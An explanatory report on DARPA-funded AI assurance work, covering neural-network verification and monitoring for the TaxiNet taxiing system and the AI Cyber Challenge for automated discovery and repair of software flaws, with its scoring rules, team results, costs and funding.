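Verification tries to cover every input in a given range, including those nobody has tested. One technique calculates bounds on each neuron's value. If a neuron computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 (2 × 0.4 − 0.3) and 1.1 (2 × 0.6 − 0.1). A verifier carries such bounds through the network, layer by layer, to the final output. If every output within the final bounds is safe, the network is safe for every input in the range. But the bounds tend to be too wide, because each step allows for values that can't occur together.

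To get a tighter answer, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. Many networks use a neuron called a ReLU, which passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero, so each neuron has two cases. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes aircraft collision-avoidance networks with six hidden layers of 50 such neurons each. The 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verifiers can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network.

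During operation, a monitor checks for conditions that the earlier evidence didn't cover. DARPA planned monitors that would detect when the surroundings had drifted from the training data. A guard can then override the learned component, for instance by stopping the vehicle. If the monitor is too sensitive, the vehicle keeps stopping unnecessarily, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the guard acts too late.

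The safety argument, or "assurance case", links each claim about the system to evidence. In its briefing for prospective bidders, DARPA marked some evidence as conditional. For example, a proof might show that an aircraft stays on the runway as long as its position estimate is off by less than a meter. The monitor provides information on whether that condition still holds. Karsai said in *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI* that Vanderbilt University's project aimed to make the traditional safety argument "a dynamic, operational concept". Collins Aerospace worked with Stanford University and others on assurance cases that a computer could check.

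### The taxiing aircraft

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system, became a common test for these methods. Its neural network uses an image from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centerline and its heading error. A simple controller uses these two estimates to steer. Several research groups have worked on versions of TaxiNet, so their results are better evidence of the state of the methods than of what DARPA's funding produced.

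In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) began by searching for failures. They described runway scenarios in a programming language made for the purpose and ran them in the X-Plane flight simulator. They then sorted the failures into distinct types, confirmed the causes with further tests and retrained the network. The retrained network eliminated several types of failure and followed the centerline better overall, though a search like this can't show that no failures remain.

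*SAVER* (2024) reports a statistical test of a similar system, modeled on a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 meters per second. The aircraft starts 5 meters off the centerline with a heading error of 10 degrees. The steering rule is φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, where p is the distance in meters and θ the heading error in degrees, so the first command is about 8 degrees back toward the center. The researchers added random noise to the camera images and tested whether the aircraft had at least a 90 percent chance of being within 1 meter of the centerline after 100 meters. The system failed the test, and the researchers attributed the failure to the corrupted images.

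Proving properties of the whole loop of camera, network and aircraft is harder still, because the verifier needs a mathematical description of the image the camera would produce from each position. Researchers have used as that description a second neural network that generates runway images from a position and heading. Any proof then covers only the images that the second network can generate.

Earlier researchers also had to make the problem much smaller. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes how they reduced color images of 200 by 360 pixels to grayscale images of 8 by 16, cutting the input from 216,000 numbers to 128, and replaced the image generator with a smaller network that imitated it. The full TaxiNet has 24 layers, according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), so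 a proof about the reduced system does not apply to it.

That paper derives the assumptions about the large network under which the rest of the system stays safe, instead of proving properties of the network directly. Engineers can check these assumptions while the aircraft is moving, which connects verification to monitoring, but they learn of a violation only when it happens.

*VeriX* (2022) combines verification with explanation. RISE estimates each pixel's importance from random samples, while VeriX looks for a set of pixels and proves that, as long as they stay fixed, limited changes to the others can't move the output beyond a set tolerance. The researchers tested it on a taxiing network whose distance estimates were off by 0.82 meters on average. Proving which pixels mattered would not have made those estimates accurate enough for a 1-meter limit.

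As of 2024, researchers could prove useful properties of small networks and use sampling to estimate the reliability of somewhat larger systems. Even the larger systems are tiny compared with the language models of 2026.

### Later programs and military use

Later DARPA programs addressed parts of this problem. Through Learning Introspective Control, which opened for proposals in August 2021, DARPA sought machines that could revise their own control rules after damage or other events their designers hadn't predicted, rather than rely only on a fixed fallback. In 2022, DARPA called for proposals for another program, ANSR, to develop systems that combine machine learning with symbolic reasoning, the rule-based approach of the first wave. Explicit rules are easier to inspect and verify, so DARPA tried to build assurance into the design rather than add it to a finished network.

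DARPA's EDGE program continued XAI's focus on users. According to ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA Program Aims to Help Autonomous System Operators Understand AI Process*, EDGE aimed to design interfaces that help operators respond when an automated system behaves unexpectedly. This aim fits the XAI finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong.

In May 2022 the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) published *Assured Autonomy* (2022) and *XAI* (2022), short entries on the two older programs. *Assured Autonomy* anticipates that the program's tools will be incorporated into commercial and military design software. Neither entry names a military system that uses the results. Turek named GE Healthcare and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organization, as XAI's outside partners. IARPA worked with the program on poisoned classifiers.

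## The AI Cyber Challenge: automatic repair of software flaws

In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), DARPA asked for complete systems that could find and repair security flaws in software without human help, whereas XAI and Assured Autonomy had produced methods that other engineers would have to build into products. DARPA ran the program as a prize competition, which let it pay for performance on a common test instead of choosing a few proposals to fund in advance. To accept a prize, teams had to release their systems as open-source software, according to DARPA (2024).

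DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, in which autonomous systems attacked and defended simplified programs built for the event. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report on AIxCC, describes the newer contest as a move to real open-source software. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists among the agency's aims starting new security companies and getting open-source projects to adopt AI tools.

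DARPA announced the challenge in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference, and 42 teams entered. The semifinal a year later reduced them to seven teams from universities and security companies. After three unscored practice rounds, the scored final began on June 26, 2025, and ran for about 143 hours. DARPA announced the winners at DEF CON on August 8.

### How a round worked

The organizers planted flaws in widely used programs, such as the network analyzer Wireshark. They wrote most of these flaws by hand, modeling them on past ones, so that language models would not have seen the answers in training. In a "full scan", a system had 12 hours to search an entire program. In a "delta scan", it had six hours to find flaws that a set of changes had introduced or exposed. Each system received up to eight challenges at once and had no general internet access.

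A system proved that a flaw existed by submitting an input that made the program crash. The organizers ran the input to confirm the crash. The system could also submit a patch, a change to the source code to remove the flaw. The organizers rebuilt the program with the patch and tried every crashing input they had for that flaw, including those from rival teams. They then tested the program's normal functions, and people reviewed the patches after the round.

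Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) points out that this procedure let a team expose a rival's incomplete patch by finding another way to trigger the same flaw. The rules also banned patches that merely hid a problem. In DARPA's example, a team could not delete every instruction that frees memory to stop a program from freeing the same memory twice.

### Scoring

A proof was worth up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Systems could earn 1 more point by judging correctly whether a bug report from the organizers was true. All these values fell steadily to half by the deadline. For proofs and patches, the multiplier was:

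time multiplier = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

A system could also "bundle" a proof with the patch for the same flaw, which added half their combined value. A wrong pairing subtracted that amount. DARPA then adjusted the total for accuracy:

challenge score = (1 − (1 − r)⁴) × (proofs + patches + report assessments + bundles)

Here r is the share of submissions that were accurate.

Suppose a system proves a flaw 3 hours into a 12-hour challenge. The time multiplier is 0.875, so the proof earns 1.75 points. A correct patch after 6 hours earns 6 × 0.75, or 4.5 points, and a correct bundle adds 3.125, bringing the total to 9.375. If the system also submits one useless patch, three of its four submissions are accurate and the score barely drops, to 9.34. With nine useless patches, only three of 12 submissions are accurate (r = 0.25), and the score falls by nearly a third, to 6.41.

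### Language models and conventional tools

All seven finalists used fuzzing, an established technique that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail. Fuzzing is fast, but it works poorly when a program accepts only inputs in a complicated format. Six teams used language models to read the code and write better starting inputs, and five used them to try to construct a crashing input directly. Conventional tools then ran the program on the models' inputs to check whether it crashed.

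To repair a flaw, a language model received the crash report, searched the code for the cause and proposed a patch. Ordinary software tools then rebuilt the program and repeated the crash test. If the patch failed, the model could use the result in its next attempt.

The teams divided the work differently. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, ran eight patching agents with different designs and many search tools. Trail of Bits, a small New York company, broke the job into fixed steps and used mid-priced models where conventional tools fell short. Theori, a US and South Korean team, gave its models the most freedom to direct the work.

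### Semifinal and final results

The table draws on DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) and slides from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, which the program's manager, Carney, presented at DEF CON. Percentages are shares of all planted flaws unless a row is labeled otherwise.

| Measure | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
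| Flaws planted | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Previously unknown real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Average cost per successful task | Not given | About $152 |
| Prizes | $2 million to each of seven teams | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million |

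The 68 percent patched in the final is a share of all 63 planted flaws, although DARPA's announcement describes it as a share of those "identified". Early accounts, such as Cybersecurity Dive's, give 77 percent found and 61 percent patched because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number.

These totals combine all seven teams' results, so a user of any one system should expect less. Kim and colleagues report that Team Atlanta's system found 43 flaws and Trail of Bits' found 28. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by organizers and finalists, shows how much the teams differed in cost and accuracy. The patch counts exclude duplicates.

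| Team | Score | Computing and model costs | Correct patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 31 of 37 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 19 of 24 |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 20 of 63 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 14 of 60 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 11 of 11 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 3 of 4 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 1 of 3 |

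Theori would have finished second without its accuracy penalty. Breakdowns affected the ranking even more. One Wireshark challenge generated about a terabyte of files, which is probably why Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems stopped scoring partway through. 42-b3yond-6ug found many flaws but lost most of its patch points because of a submission bug. The scores therefore reflect reliable engineering as much as skill at finding and fixing flaws.

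The figure of $152 per task probably counts duplicates, since Lacrosse's system alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. DARPA counted a proof, patch, report assessment or bundle as a task. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successful tasks, but Zhang and colleagues counted only 590 submissions without duplicates, some of them wrong.

A more useful figure is the cost per correct patch, which was about $1,600 for Theori, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $3,300 for Team Atlanta. These amounts include the cost of finding the flaws as well as fixing them, but not two years of development. DARPA compared its $152 with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. That comparison favors the automated systems because a bounty has to cover the finder's labor.

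### What planted flaws can show

Planting flaws lets the organizers calculate what share of them a system has found, which nobody can do for a real program because the total number of flaws is unknown. But the 86 percent success rate depends on which flaws the organizers chose, and many were fairly easy. Under laboratory conditions, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with fuzzing alone. Some of the flaws were backdoors with a telltale label, and a patch only had to delete them. The contest also excluded flaws that don't cause a detectable failure, such as a program showing one customer another's records.

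The previously unknown flaws are better evidence than the planted ones of how the systems would perform on real software. Teams patched 11 of the 18 in DARPA's count, or 61 percent, compared with 80 percent of the planted flaws they found. All 11 were in Java programs, and the teams patched none of the six in C. Zhang and colleagues count 25 previously unknown flaws, of which teams patched 12.

A patch can also pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave two general patching agents a crashing input for each planted flaw and had experts review the patches that passed. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 26 of 57 from a simple agent built by Team Atlanta. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. Others cut off an endless loop after a fixed number of steps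 without correcting its cause. The two top-scoring teams did better, but 16 to 21 percent of their patches were incorrect.

An open-source maintainer would therefore still have to read each patch. In the Claude Code experiment, the model cost about $120 and expert review took a person-week.

### How much the language models contributed

Fuzzing alone found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, partly because the Java programs needed more structured inputs. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, 14 of them in Java. Most of the 22 were in delta scans, where a model could read a short set of changes and identify the flaw.

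Zhang and colleagues attribute this gain largely to language models, because three of the teams had added little else to basic fuzzing. The inference is reasonable, but they did not rerun the same systems without the models. On this evidence, the models may account for up to about two-fifths of the planted flaws found, and conventional methods could have found most of the rest. The models contributed much more to repair, since they wrote the patches.

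Teams spent $82,000 of the $359,000 on the models and the rest on cloud computing. Zhang and colleagues judged that a system using only basic fuzzing and a basic patching agent could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

### Use after the contest

DARPA released four of the systems on the day it announced the winners and scheduled the other three for later that month. DARPA and the health research agency ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated the technology into software for critical infrastructure.

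The code was hard to use even after it was published. The systems ran on large groups of cloud computers with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while many open-source maintainers need something that runs cheaply on one machine. In 2026 Zhang and colleagues wrote that lighter versions, common interfaces and a workflow from discovery to accepted patch still had to be developed. OSS-CRS, a Georgia Tech project, has begun to address some of these needs. DARPA also continues to fund work on finding flaws. Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026) announces a project on software used in military communications.

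The models that teams used in the final, such as Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and o3, are now dated. By early 2026, Zhang and colleagues were describing a jump in ability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and patch flaws (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have also beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK's AI Security Institute had built to test hacking ability (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*).

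The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to what AI can do now. But success on the British test demonstrates skill at attack and is little evidence that a model's patches preserve a program's normal behavior. Testing new models on DARPA's planted flaws would also be inconclusive if their training data included the published answers.

Stronger models may make much of the finalists' complex software unnecessary. The checks on patches will probably be needed for longer, because a maintainer has to rebuild the program, retry the input that caused the crash and test normal functions no matter which model wrote the patch.

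### Who paid

DARPA put the total prize fund at $29.5 million. The semifinal and final awards in the table come to $22.5 million. The two results announcements do not itemize the other $7 million or separate DARPA's share of the fund from ARPA-H's.

ARPA-H is part of the Department of Health and Human Services and receives its money through the appropriations subcommittees for labor, health and education. The Defense Subcommittee therefore controlled only DARPA's part of the contest.

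Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team. They had donated smaller amounts for the semifinal, and Microsoft provided cloud credits for that round. The credits lowered the teams' development costs and gave the companies a demanding test of their products.

The House Appropriations Committee approved its fiscal 2026 bill two weeks before the scored round began. The committee's report does not name the challenge in its text on defense-wide research.
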